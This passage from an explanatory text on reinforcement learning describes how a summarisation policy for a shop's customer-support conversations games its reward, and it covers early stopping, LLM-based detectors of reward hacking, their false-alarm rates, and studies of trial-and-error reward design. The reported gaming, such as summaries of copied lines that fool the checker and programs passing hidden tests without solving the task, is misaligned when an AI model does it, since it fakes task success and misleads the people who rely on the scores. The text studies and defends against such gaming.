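| 400 | 0.93 | 69% | 80 | 74% | 0% | 0.41 |

The team should keep the checkpoint from step 200, because the first two rules both apply at step 300, where the held-out score has dropped by 5 points and copying has risen by 22. The last row shows what would have happened if training had continued. No problem is visible in the reward, length or refusal rate at any point.

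The decline occurred because the highest-scoring summaries consist largely of copied lines, such as "I can refund that by Friday", without saying who wrote them or whether the customer accepted. The checker marks every line as supported and the judge finds a promise, but a colleague can't tell what the shop has agreed to do. The policy has learned to write summaries that score higher than the extract in the probe set, which scored 0.85.

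When a team picks the checkpoint with the highest score, that score slightly overstates the checkpoint's quality, because chance may have raised it. The team should therefore measure the chosen checkpoint again on new conversations before reporting a result.

Deciding how often to check for gaming during training is harder, because a test of the starting policy can't show which early checks are safe to skip. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of gaming as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs game the reward. It found that a model that games more at the start doesn't necessarily reach onset sooner, and that the same model can reach it at very different times under different training settings.

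*EvalStop* (2026) tested stopping training runs when a held-out score declines, and compared how often to check that score. Checking after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1%. The training runs appear to be simulated, so the exact savings may differ in real ones. When a rule based only on the training loss stopped a run, it was right about 52% of the time, because the loss levelled off in healthy runs too.

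### Automatic detection of gaming

Reading samples takes time, and a reader may overlook a habit that looks harmless in any one text. Wang and colleagues used a language-model agent to read the samples instead. The agent receives the step, prompt, rubric, output and score for each sample in the training log, but is not told the judge's hidden bias. It compares early samples with late ones, guesses what habit has developed, writes code to count it, and then narrows down when it began.

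To test the agent, the researchers defined the onset of gaming in each run as the step at which the biased reward had moved away from the unbiased score and the shortcut had become common among the highest-scoring outputs. The agent found the gaming in all six runs, and its estimates of the onset were wrong by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step separately, missed the gaming in three of the six runs, even though one of them was shown the scores.

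The test was fairly easy in one respect, because each run had a single planted bias. All six runs contained gaming, so the test did not measure the rate of false alarms.

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked six inexpensive language models to judge whether each of 5,021 texts, from six existing datasets, was an example of gaming the task. The best model gave a gamed text a higher suspicion score than a clean one about 96% of the time. The models wrongly flagged 2.2% to 35.3% of clean texts. On texts that game a score through style, such as padding, the two best models with full results were about 95% accurate. The four strongest models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long transcripts of models using tools than on the other texts.

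Even a false-alarm rate of 2.2% is a problem when gaming is rare. Suppose that 1% of the shop's summaries game the reward and a detector catches 90% of them. Among 10,000 summaries, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 218, so most of its warnings would be false. The share of summaries flagged would still be informative, because it would rise from about 3% to 11% if the share gaming the reward rose from 1% to 10%. A detector like this is therefore better for tracking a trend than for rejecting individual summaries.

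The shop could expect somewhat worse accuracy than Quan and colleagues found. In some of their tasks the prompt shows how the answer will be scored, for example by counting positive words in a recommendation letter, which makes gaming easier to recognise. A support conversation has no such clue. Their accuracy figures also exclude sycophancy, which appears only in a separate multiple-choice part of the benchmark. Removing the policy's reasoning from the transcripts made one detector more accurate but another less so, so a team should test a detector on the team's own texts before relying on it.

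A detector can also trigger early stopping. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that, for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, stopping when the detector gave a warning worked better than a KL penalty in comparisons judged by GPT-4. Other automatic checks can miss gaming too. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of gaming in programming tasks, some programs passed hidden tests without solving the problem.

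### Revising the reward after a run

After the failed run, the shop's team will probably add a deduction for copying and train again. It may then adjust the weights, the length limit and β, comparing held-out scores each time. Such trial and error is common in reinforcement learning. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way.

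The researchers then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly students, design a reward for an agent that moves around a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants chose a reward value for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, along with a training algorithm and its settings.

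More than half of the final rewards (53%) failed to encode the task, because in at least one arrangement of food and water, the policy that earned the most reward did not keep the agent fed as well as possible. This was mainly because participants ranked the four situations by how good they seemed and forgot that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, because that is better than being both. The best policy was then to stay at the water and keep drinking. Most rewards (83%) worked when food and water were close together, so testing only easy cases would have missed many mistakes.

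Participants also overfitted their rewards to the algorithm and settings they were using. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy arrangement, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a broad definition of overfitting, since the submitted reward may still have been the best choice for the participant's own algorithm.

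A larger computer experiment gives stronger evidence that how well a reward works depends on the training setup. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed, then changed the learning rate or the discount factor and ranked them again. The rank correlations were only 0.04 to 0.12. For 107 rewards compared across four algorithms, they ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. These results come from one small grid world, and the effect may be weaker for language models because they start with far more ability. But the effect is consistent with the RewardBench 2 result, in which good reward models failed with a different line of policies.

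The shop therefore needs a new monitored run whenever the policy or β changes, even if the reward worked before. Repeated revisions also make the held-out evaluator less reliable. Its answers never enter the reward, but the team has used them to choose the reward, so the final version may suit those 200 conversations better than others. The team should set aside another group of conversations at the start, with different staff to answer the questions, and use that group only once, to test the policy it intends to release.
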